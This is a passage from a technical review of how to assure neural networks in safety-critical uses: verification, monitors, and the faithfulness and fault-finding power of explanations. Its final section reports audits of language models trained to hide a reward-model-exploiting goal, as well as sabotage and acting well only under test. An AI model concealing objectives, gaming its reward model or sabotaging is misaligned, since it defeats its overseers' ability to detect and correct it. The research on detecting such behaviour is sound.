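Researchers built safety nets for two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X. The horizontal version, which advises turns, has 40 networks, one for each combination of eight values of time to closest approach and five previous advisories. The vertical version, which advises climbs and descents, has nine networks.

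| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Situations per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the smaller tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both would fit on current hardware and match the original table in every stored situation. On a workstation, each took less than a ten-thousandth of a second to produce an output, while ACAS X updates its advice about once a second.

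The savings in memory are less convincing than the agreement. The 4 GiB figure is for ACAS X, and these versions are far smaller. For instance, the horizontal one assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Its 40 networks cover about 2.15 million situations, so a plain list of the best advisories, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB, less than half the size of the safety net. For the vertical version, a plain list would take about 35 MiB, while the safety net takes 223 MiB. The researchers estimate that tighter storage would shrink the vertical safety net to about 20 MiB. The method may save more at full scale, but they have not built a version that large.

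The guarantee also has gaps between the stored situations. The horizontal table records the other aircraft's bearing in steps of 9 degrees, so rounding can move it by up to 4.5 degrees, or about 1,650 feet to one side at a range of 21,000 feet. The original system blends the scores of neighbouring situations instead of rounding. An earlier safety net by Mathieu Damour and colleagues used formal verification to prove agreement across continuous regions, but only for one pair of speeds and one time to closest approach.

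Even perfect agreement with the table shows only that the network copies it. If the developers' model of how aircraft move is wrong, the table will contain bad advice, and the safety net will reproduce it exactly.

Within these limits, containment lets engineers use more powerful networks, as Koeppe and colleagues hoped explanation would. An engineer could use a network of any size because the smaller table corrects its errors. A poor network increases memory use but doesn't make the advice less accurate. The researchers tried networks with two to seven hidden layers and 25 to 200 units per layer. They found little benefit beyond five layers or 100 units per layer, so being able to use a larger network helped little here.

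### Deciding when to distrust the network

Most networks have no complete table of correct answers to check against. For these, engineers can add a run-time monitor, which checks each input or output during operation and switches control to a fallback when something looks wrong. The fallback may be a simpler controller, a person or a safe action such as abandoning a landing.

Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, describe a monitor based on formal verification. Software groups similar training examples that share a label and finds the centre of each group. A verification tool then looks for the largest distance r from each centre within which the network always gives that label. In service, the monitor would accept an input only if it lay within r of a centre.

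The proof shows only that the network's answer is constant within each region. If a region contains an unusual case that belongs to another category, the network will misclassify it despite the proof. If the regions are small, the monitor will also reject many ordinary inputs, so the fallback must be safe to use often. A crew can abandon a landing and try again, but a collision-avoidance system has no such option seconds before impact.

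A good monitor could greatly reduce the testing. Suppose the network gives a dangerous output less than once in 100,000 hours, and the monitor misses fewer than one dangerous output in 10,000. If the two fail independently, the combined rate is below

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

By the 3/p rule, engineers could support the first figure with 300,000 hours of testing and the second with 30,000 dangerous outputs, most of which they would have to create artificially. This would replace three billion hours of testing, but only if the network and the monitor fail independently. Fog that hides a runway from the network may also make the image look normal to the monitor. To measure how often both fail together, engineers would again have to test for a very rare event.

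### When nobody can write the requirement

The most serious objection to this approach is that a proof needs a precise statement of what the network should do. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) makes this a condition for using formal methods. In collision avoidance, the table provides that statement. The property was also easy to write for the lane-change network that Cheng and colleagues verified, because the network's inputs included the positions of nearby vehicles as numbers.

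Suppose a network must report a pedestrian whenever a camera image contains one. To verify that it does, an engineer would have to define every arrangement of pixels that shows a pedestrian, including people who are crouching, carrying umbrellas or half hidden by a van. Nobody can write that definition, and a program that could apply it would itself be a pedestrian detector.

Testing is less affected, because people can label images without defining what they see. But Cheng and colleagues point out that the labelled images then become part of the specification, even though nobody has written down the rules they contain. They therefore proposed checking the training data as carefully as a written requirement. In their own case, they confirmed that the data contained no examples of the dangerous lane change, but the worst cases still varied from network to network.

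For images, verification tools usually prove a substitute property, which is that the answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a set amount. This is useful to know, but the proof can also hold for a network that misses a pedestrian in the original image and in every altered version. The changes are also tiny, and in the competition's indoor recognition problems the camera movements are of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

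A more promising substitute uses a second network to generate the images. In one set of competition problems, a generator receives a distance and four numbers that vary the scene, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the picture. Engineers can then require the estimate to be within a set number of metres of the distance they requested. As the table above shows, the winning tool disproved this requirement more often than it proved it. Even a successful proof would cover only pictures that the generator can produce, so it would not cover foggy scenes if the generator never draws fog.

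Defenders of explanation think it can help engineers find missing requirements, because people can often recognise a bad reason that they would not have thought to forbid. If a heatmap shows that a pedestrian detector responds to the stripes of a crossing, an engineer can add a requirement to detect pedestrians away from crossings and test the detector against it. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, reviewed 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 and concluded that industry had a crucial need for more interpretable networks.

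A supporter of verification can reply that the assurance comes from the new requirement and its test, and that the heatmap only suggested them. That is true, but somebody has to think of the requirement. Experiments on finding faults are needed to show whether explanations suggest the right requirements often enough.

Explanation and verification can also be combined. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe explanations that come with a proof. Each explanation is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the network's answer, whatever values the other inputs take within a stated range. Suppose x and y each lie between 0 and 2, and an alarm sounds when 3x + y is more than 5. At x = 2 and y = 1, the value of x is a complete explanation, because 3x is 6 and y cannot be negative. Unlike an attribution score, this explanation is either true or false, and software can check it. For a large image network, the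 check is as hard as any other verification problem, and a person must still decide whether the pixels in the explanation belong to a pedestrian.

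## Do explanations describe what the network computes?

An explanation that software can prove must be true of the network, but engineers rarely have such a proof, so researchers test faithfulness in other ways. One of the simplest is to destroy what the network has learned and see whether the explanation changes.

### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of this kind. The weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, working back from the output layer. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so if its heatmap still picks out the bird in a photo, the heatmap does not describe what the trained network learned.

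In the label test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it predicted more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels correctly, which it could do only by memorising them. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a heatmap of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it would explain nothing about how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

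The results for several kinds of image classifier were:

| Method | How it scores the image | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output for each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Slopes at the last convolutional layer, which give a coarse map of regions | Passed |
| Guided Backprop | Gradient, with negative slopes set to zero on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided Backprop | Failed |
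| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | As described earlier | Mixed |

The result is mixed because gradient times input multiplies each slope by the pixel's brightness, so a pixel with zero brightness scores zero whatever the slope. Suppose an image has two background pixels with brightness 0 and two object pixels with brightness 5. If the trained network's slopes are 2, −1, 3 and 1, the scores are 0, 0, 15 and 5. Random slopes of −1, 2, −2 and 1 give 0, 0, −10 and 5. One score has changed sign, but a heatmap that shows only the size of the scores still highlights the object and leaves the background dark.

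Guided Backprop produced pictures much like those of a standard edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Edges often coincide with the object in a photograph, so people can easily mistake them for the features the network used.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, question what the tests prove. They point out that a handwritten digit is usually the only thing in its image, so a correct heatmap highlights the digit for a trained network and may well do so for a random one. They therefore built tasks for which they knew the right answer. In one, each image contained two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted both objects for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed this test. However, their evidence consists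 of example heatmaps judged by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues warned against.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two more problems with the weight test. First, heatmaps score better the more they change, so pure noise scores as well as anything can. Second, randomising only the upper layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation.

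Binder and colleagues compared the weight test with a test that blurs the image regions an explanation method scores highest and measures how much the network's output falls. Guided Backprop did substantially better in the blurring test than the gradient methods that had outperformed it in the weight test. The blurring test also has a weakness, because it creates images unlike any in the network's training data.

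The tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* can therefore rule out some methods but cannot rank the rest. If a heatmap stays the same when every weight changes, on a task where the correct heatmap should differ, an engineer has good reason to reject the method. Passing is much weaker evidence in a method's favour. For instance, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that DeepLIFT, which Jia and colleagues used for the ventilator model, is sensitive to randomised weights. This shows that DeepLIFT's scores depend on the network, but not that a doctor can use them to answer a question about it.

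### One score, two opposite responses

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a slightly higher temperature would raise or lower a network's output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of attribution methods cannot reliably answer such questions. The family consists of methods that are both complete and linear:

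- A method is complete if its scores add up to the output at the actual input minus the average output over the baseline.
- A method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score that its own function would get alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions. SHAP is a widely used version of Shapley values that usually takes the training data as its baseline.

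With only one input, that input receives the whole difference, as in the rubber network earlier. Consider two small networks of rectifier units:

A(x) = max(0, x)

B(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 0.75)

The baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1:

| Input | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1 (actual input) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Both networks receive a score of 1 − 0 = 1. Raising the input slightly increases A's output and reduces B's, so the engineer cannot tell from the score which way the output will move. The score still correctly measures how far the output is from its baseline value.

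Extra capacity causes the problem here. If the engineer knew that the network had a single unit of the form w max(0, x), a score of 1 would mean that w was 1 and the output must rise. B's additional unit lets the output turn downward somewhere between the baseline and the actual input, and the score does not show this.

The general proof uses the same idea:

1. Choose an input, one of its features, and a small interval around that feature's current value.
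2. Choose two different behaviours within the interval, such as rising and falling.
3. Build a network for each behaviour, and bend its output outside the interval until both networks have the same score.
4. Anyone who sees only the score must give the same answer for both networks, and will be wrong about one of them.

Let p be a rule's lowest chance of correctly recognising any rising network, and q its lowest chance for any falling one. If the rule uses only these scores, p + q is at most 1. Tossing a coin already achieves ½ + ½, so in this worst-case sense the scores are no better than guessing. The same limit applies to deciding whether the network responds to a feature at all.

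The proof applies to classes of networks flexible enough to bend in this way, including rectifier networks of moderate size. It does not apply to linear models, whose scores do reveal the response. An engineer who moves from a linear model to a flexible network therefore loses that guarantee. The theorem does not show that the scores keep getting worse as a network grows from a thousand units to a million, because both sizes may already be flexible enough for the proof to apply.

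The proof covers only the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested how often the scores mislead in practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range, and compared the actual effect with what the scores suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, the plain gradient and two related methods sometimes did much better, but on images every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tabular data had learned simpler functions. That explanation fits the concern about capacity, although images differ from tables in many other ways.

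They also show that the score can be wrong for simple models. For curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, they calculate that the score has the wrong sign for the slope at x = 1 at least a quarter of the time. Their stated condition for this result is too loose, because the baseline must also average about zero. With n = 2 and a single baseline value of 0.8, the sign is wrong only about 2 per cent of the time. So even for a simple curve, the choice of baseline can determine whether the score is useful.

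### When methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six post hoc explanation methods on four datasets and eight models and found that they often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed for the study, 84 per cent had encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve them. An engineer who doubts one method therefore may not be able to settle the matter by running several and trusting whatever they agree on.

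Disagreement doesn't prove that any method is wrong, since the methods may measure different things, as with the earlier scores of 14 and 10 for the same input. Agreement is also weak evidence that the explanations are correct. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can control during training. If developers have trained a network so that its explanations agree, that agreement doesn't independently support any of them.

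Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that when inputs are collinear, meaning that one closely tracks another, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. Here "complete" means that the ranking has no ties, not that the scores add up. Suppose two thermometers on the same pipe always give the same reading. One training run may produce a network that uses the left thermometer, and the next a network that uses the right one. A faithful ranking would change between the runs, while a stable one would be wrong for at least one network. The engineer can avoid the problem by treating the thermometers as tied, but then the ranking no longer shows which one the network depends on, which matters if one of them fails.

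People can also make explanations misleading on purpose, as researchers did in two studies that Adebayo and colleagues cite. The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues shows why this is possible. A flexible network can respond to an input in almost any way while the explanation gives that input almost any score. A developer could therefore build a network that depends on something it should ignore while its explanations look harmless. A certifier who sees only the developer's explanations cannot rule this out and needs to test the network directly.

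### Stored information that the network does not use

Hidden-state analysis avoids some of these problems because it looks at the network's own activations. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between information a researcher can recover from an activation and information the network uses.

Suppose a network predicts how far a vehicle will travel in ten seconds from its speed v. It has two units, a = 2v and b = 3v, and its output is 5a. A researcher can recover the speed exactly by dividing b by 3, but b has no effect on the output. In a large network, nobody can see this by reading the weights, so the perfect correlation between b and the speed would look like evidence that the network uses b. Koeppe and colleagues' match between a network's memory and plastic strain is also a correlation, so it does not by itself show that the network uses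 that part of its memory to compute its output.

To find out whether a network uses an activation, researchers change the activation and watch the output. If they set *b* to the value it would have at another speed, the predicted distance stays the same, but it changes if they do this to *a*. Researchers call this method activation patching, or an interchange intervention when the new value comes from a different input.

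*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from arithmetic. Adding 17 and 25 involves carrying a 1, but adding 30 and 47 does not. If certain activations in a language model store the carried 1, then copying their values from the model's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32, and any other answer is evidence against the hypothesis.

Copying activations from a run on another input has an advantage over setting them to zero, because the copied values can occur in normal use. The combination of copied and original activations may still be one that wouldn't occur, because the rest of the network is processing a different input.

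### How well circuits match the network

Mueller and colleagues used such interventions to build a benchmark, MIB, for methods that explain language models from the inside. One part of it tests circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers believe performs a particular task. To test one, they replace everything outside the circuit with activations from a different input and measure how far the model still prefers the right answer:

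faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full network − empty circuit)

Each term is the strength of that preference. If it is 4 for the full network, 0 for an empty circuit and 3 for the proposed circuit, the faithfulness is 0.75. Mueller and colleagues measured this for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections up to the whole network, and calculated the average distance from 1. The best possible result is 0. For Llama-3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, the results included:

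| Task | Random circuits | Best method | Method without interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name to end a sentence | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| Addition and subtraction | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Easy science questions | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Harder science questions | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.76 |

The best methods did well, especially on the narrow tasks. The method in the last column selects a connection when the output of one part resembles the input of the next, without checking whether the connection affects the answer. It usually beat random circuits but did slightly worse than them on two of these tasks.

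A circuit can reproduce a network's behaviour without being the mechanism the network uses. To test for this, Mueller and colleagues also used a model trained to contain a known circuit, and measured how often each method ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it. The best method did so for 81 per cent of pairs, compared with 44 per cent for random scores. Directly measuring the effect of removing each connection scored 28 per cent. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for that method because it is slow, and it misses effects that appear only when several connections change together.

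*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) cites an earlier finding that circuits can overlap heavily and still differ in faithfulness. So even if two teams find nearly the same circuit, their agreement does not confirm that it explains the network.

Another part of MIB tests whether researchers can find a specific variable, such as the carried 1. In Gemma-2, a model with 2 billion parameters, the results were no better than chance. In Llama-3.1, interventions produced the predicted answer at most 65 per cent of the time. Either the models do not use a carried 1, or they store it in a form these methods cannot find.

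*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that more flexible, non-linear methods for finding variables later did much better on the benchmark. These methods need careful controls, because a translation that is flexible enough may create the match it is supposed to detect.

For these variables, Mueller and colleagues excluded every example the model got wrong, so the explanations describe only successful cases. This is reasonable for studying how a model performs a task, but a safety engineer also needs to know what the network computes when it fails.

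### Sparse features and random baselines

Individual units often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. To try to solve this, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. They then look at what activates each feature and give it a name, such as "words expressing kindness".

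In MIB, these features were generally no better than the raw units. Mueller and colleagues tested where Gemma-2 stored its chosen answer to easy science questions. Swapping selected raw units produced the predicted result 82 per cent of the time on average across layers, compared with 70 per cent for sparse features. A method trained to locate the stored answer reached 88 per cent.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. They generated 3,200 features, about 20 of which were active at a time, and compressed them into 100 numbers. Some features were much more common than others, as in real networks. Four designs of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and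 the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones. This is a serious limitation for safety work, where the feature an engineer most needs to find may represent a rare hazard.

They also trained autoencoders on activations from real language models, along with versions that had some components fixed at or near random values:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
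|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predicting when a feature is active from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of identifying a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success in changing one fact while leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If a partly random autoencoder scores almost as well as a trained one, a good score is poor evidence that the features are real. But the most successful random baseline could still learn a good deal, because each feature's direction could move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions, the share of variation reproduced fell to 0.58. They present their results as a criticism of the measures rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

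A more direct check is to run the rest of the network on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations and compare the outputs, as *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) does. Barez and colleagues give a formula for the share of performance that survives. If the network's error is normally 2, rises to 10 when researchers remove the activations, and is 2.4 with the reconstruction, the share is (10 − 2.4)/(10 − 2), or 95 per cent. Even with an average of 95 per cent, the reconstruction could fail completely on a few rare inputs.

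### Questions that explanations can answer

Defenders of explanation can accept these results and reply that researchers have often asked too much of one method. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient correctly detects whether a sufficiently small change in one feature affects the output. The slopes of networks A and B above are 1 and −2 at the actual input, so the gradient distinguishes them. But it does not show how far the engineer can move the input before the slope changes.

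For larger changes, the engineer can run the network repeatedly. Suppose the output can never change faster than the input, both measured as fractions of their range. The engineer wants to detect an output change of more than 1 per cent when a single feature moves by up to 5 per cent. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, n random trials succeed with a probability of at least

1 − 0.6ⁿ

Five trials give 92 per cent. For ten features that change together, they calculate that about 20,000 trials would give more than 90 per cent. The method is reliable for a few features, but the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features, so it would be impractical for a whole image. It is also a form of testing, so the engineer no longer needs an attribution score.

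Attribution can still suggest which change to test. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to find the source tag on the horse photographs, then tested the finding by cutting the tag out. Circuit methods can be defended in a similar way, since the best of them closely reproduced a model's behaviour on narrow tasks with a clear right answer. In both cases researchers asked a limited question and checked the answer with an intervention.

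### A faithfulness test for an engineering model

An engineer could apply the same standard to the idealised metal bar, with a stiffness of 1 and a yield stress of 0.6. Suppose someone claims that one component of a recurrent network's memory stores the plastic strain and that the network uses it to calculate stress. A convincing test would include these steps:

1. Predict the result in advance. Pull one bar to a strain of 1 and return it to 0.5, which leaves a plastic strain of 0.4 and a stress of 0.1. Pull another to 0.7 and return it to 0.5, which leaves a plastic strain of 0.1 and a stress of 0.4. Copying the component from the second run into the first should raise the predicted stress from 0.1 to 0.4.
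2. Copy only that component. Copying the whole memory would give the right stress in any accurate network, however it stored the history.
3. Copy randomly chosen components of the same size for comparison. They should have much less effect.
4. Continue loading after the swap. At a strain of 0.8, the stress should reach its limit of 0.6, whereas without the swap it would be 0.4.
5. Repeat this across the test set, including sequences on which the network predicts badly, and report the largest error as well as the average.
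6. Run the original analysis on an untrained network. Its memory also responds to the load, so its main component might resemble plastic strain on a plot.

Steps 2 and 3 follow the recommendations of Barez and colleagues, who also advise repeating the analysis with different random starting points. A swap may also only partly succeed. If it raised the stress only to 0.3, the component would account for two thirds of the expected change. The missing 0.1 is a sixth of the yield stress, which might be acceptable in a rough design study but not in a safety calculation.

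The result would apply only to the network that the engineer tested. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) similarly requires researchers who interpret a model's neurons to repeat nine checks for every new model. Two of these compare the interpretation with what chance or the arithmetic alone would produce, and if either fails, researchers should not interpret the model at all. An engineer who wants a larger network would likewise have to repeat the swap on it. The larger network might predict stress more accurately but spread its representation of plastic strain over many components. The swap would then fail, and the engineer would have a worse explanation of the larger network than of the smaller one.

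## Do explanations expose dangerous faults, and do they still do so in larger networks?

A network can use plastic strain correctly and still have a dangerous fault elsewhere. An engineer who wants to justify a larger network also needs to know how often explanations help people find faults that test scores miss.

### Two faults behind good test scores

The best-known success comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate model was a neural network, but a program that learned readable rules from the same records concluded that asthma lowers the risk of death.

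Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death described the records correctly, but a hospital that followed it would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home. Testing on held-back records could not reveal the problem, because the asthma patients in those records had received intensive care too.

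The researchers rejected the network and chose logistic regression. They could have corrected for asthma, but they could not tell what similar patterns the network might contain. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana and colleagues, 2015) describes this decision and presents a new model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. The asthma effect appeared as a term that doctors could read and delete, and the model revealed other patterns of the same kind.

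This case supports Rudin's argument for readable models more than it supports post hoc explanation, because the researchers inferred the network's fault from a different model trained on the same records, without explaining the network itself.

The source tag on the horse photographs better supports post hoc explanation, because Lapuschkin and colleagues found it with heatmaps of the classifier itself. As in the asthma case, people who saw the model's reason recognised that it was a bad one.

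### Planting faults on purpose

Researchers can measure how often explanations fail to expose faults by building a fault into a network and checking whether people find it using the explanations. Success stories can't show this, because nobody can report a fault that everyone missed.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using images that showed every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then classified empty scenes of sky and bamboo with 97 per cent accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers applied 15 attribution methods and scored each heatmap by its visual similarity to a correct one, where 1 means identical.

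The scores depended heavily on which map counted as correct. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against a map that marked only the background, and the other two scored below 0.08. When the map was weighted by each method's own heatmap of the empty background, all 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98, with one rising from 0.075 to 0.98. This second comparison partly matches each method against itself, so a method that always highlighted the same arbitrary patch of sky could score well.

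The second fault was the deliberate mislabelling of 10 per cent of the training images. The heatmap of a mislabelled image looked much like the heatmap from a network trained with the correct label, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. This is unsurprising because a heatmap shows where the important pixels are, and a dog labelled "bird" is still in the same place.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw images of dogs, the network's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. One of the three methods was SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the image. The median ratings were:

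| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Testers firmly rejected the network trained with wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Most testers noticed that the heatmaps for the network that relied on backgrounds didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Testers who saw heatmaps made with integrated gradients gave it the same median rating as the sound network. The study reports no group that saw only predictions, so its results don't show how much the heatmaps helped.

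### Heatmaps that accuse a sound network

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a larger set of tests. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images for one category. In one task, the tag appeared on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

To confirm that a network depended on the cue, they added the cue to images from other categories and counted how often the network's answer changed to the cue's category. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10 per cent.

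They then gave tagged images to both kinds of network and measured how closely each heatmap resembled a map that marked only the tag. In each pair below, the first number is for the faulty network and the second is for the sound one:

| Task | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.81 / 0.61 |
| Knee arthritis from X-rays | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.76 / 0.63 |
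| Dog breeds | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The heatmaps marked the tag in the faulty networks, but they marked it almost as strongly in networks that did not use it. For dog breeds, the gradient marked the tag slightly more strongly in the sound network than in the faulty one. Guided Backprop, which failed the weight test described earlier, was the best at marking the tag in faulty networks but also gave the strongest false alarms. The tag's sharp edges may explain both results.

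The blurred background was harder. All the attribution methods struggled to reveal it, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

They also tested TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how strongly an output responds to a concept, such as "stripes", that a user defines with example images. Influence functions, which the ventilator study also used, identify the most influential training images. TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it can only test concepts that somebody has thought of.

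Finally, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one group that the network might rely on misleading cues and did not tell the other. The median ratings were:

| What participants saw | Not told, sound network | Not told, faulty network | Told, sound network | Told, faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
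| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led participants to reject the faulty network unless they had been warned, and that only TCAV led warned participants to do so. The medians support this but also allow a milder reading. With or without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores rated the faulty network one point lower than the sound one. With TCAV, the warning lowered both ratings by a point, taking the faulty network from 3 to 2. A median of 3 might prompt a careful organisation to investigate, but it would not stop a release by itself.

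### Confirming a suspicion and finding a surprise

According to Adebayo and colleagues, post hoc explanations can reveal that a network relies on a visible cue if the engineer already knows which cue to look for. Explanations worked best in this case, but a direct test could replace them. For example, an engineer who suspects that a network relies on a hospital tag can paste the tag onto other X-rays and count how many answers change, as the researchers did to check their own networks. This test gives a failure rate and does not depend on anyone's reading of a heatmap.

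An unsuspected fault is more dangerous, and the evidence on it is less clear. The researchers compared heatmaps from faulty and sound networks on ordinary images without the tag. The heatmaps differed for the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But two sound networks trained separately might differ just as much, and an engineer usually has no second network for comparison.

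*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post hoc explanations may still detect unknown cues. It evaluates them by comparing explanations from networks with and without a planted fault. This can show that the fault affects the explanations, but someone without a sound network for comparison may not be able to recognise the effect.

The source tag seems to contradict the pessimistic results, since nobody planted it. However, it was unusually easy to come across. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried it, so an analyst who looked at 14 random ones had a 96 per cent chance of seeing at least one tag:

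1 − 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.96

If a cue appears in one image in 10,000, the analyst needs about 30,000 heatmaps for a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once, by the same 3/p rule that applies to testing. The analyst must then notice it. Lapuschkin and colleagues' method of grouping heatmaps by similarity makes large numbers of them easier to review, but a single unusual heatmap might not form a group.

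The asthma rule was easy to find for a different reason. A readable model states a rule like this once for every patient it covers, so doctors did not have to come across a patient whose prediction revealed it. A heatmap explains the prediction for only one input.

### Auditing models with hidden objectives

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025, describes a similar experiment on a large language model. Researchers trained the model to pursue a concealed goal of getting high scores from its reward model, including by exploiting that reward model's errors. A reward model is a separate network that scores answers during training. When people asked the language model about its goal, its answers did not reveal it.

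Four teams then investigated without knowing what the goal was. Three found it, using a mix of sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing answers, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only question the model, did not find the goal.

This shows that access to more than the model's answers can help, but not that interpretability made the difference, because the successful teams had both the network's internals and its training data, while the unsuccessful team had neither. All four teams also knew there was something to find, which made them more like the participants Adebayo and colleagues had warned than like an engineer checking an apparently normal network.

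*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a later method that provides more direct evidence. The method trains two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation from the original model into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must carry much of the information in the activation.

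AI agents used the tool to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. They did better than the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data. This is better evidence for interpretability than the 2025 exercise, because the agents could not have found the answer by searching the data.

The descriptions still need independent checks because training rewards the two copies for accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward readable or faithful descriptions. In principle, the copies could use a phrase to mean something other than its ordinary meaning, so that the second copy reconstructs the activation perfectly while a person reads something false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions became more informative during training for three Claude models, and they corroborated their case studies with other methods.

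Some kinds of fault are also easier to expose than others. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a January 2026 study titled "Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur". A model that sabotages openly is a useful test case, but it is easier to catch than one that behaves well whenever it appears to be under test.

### What happens as networks grow

The planted-fault experiments with image classifiers mostly tested which explanations work, not how their success changes with network size. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, studied the effect of size in nine vision networks. They showed people example images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. If people answer correctly, the examples have helped them understand what the unit responds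 to.

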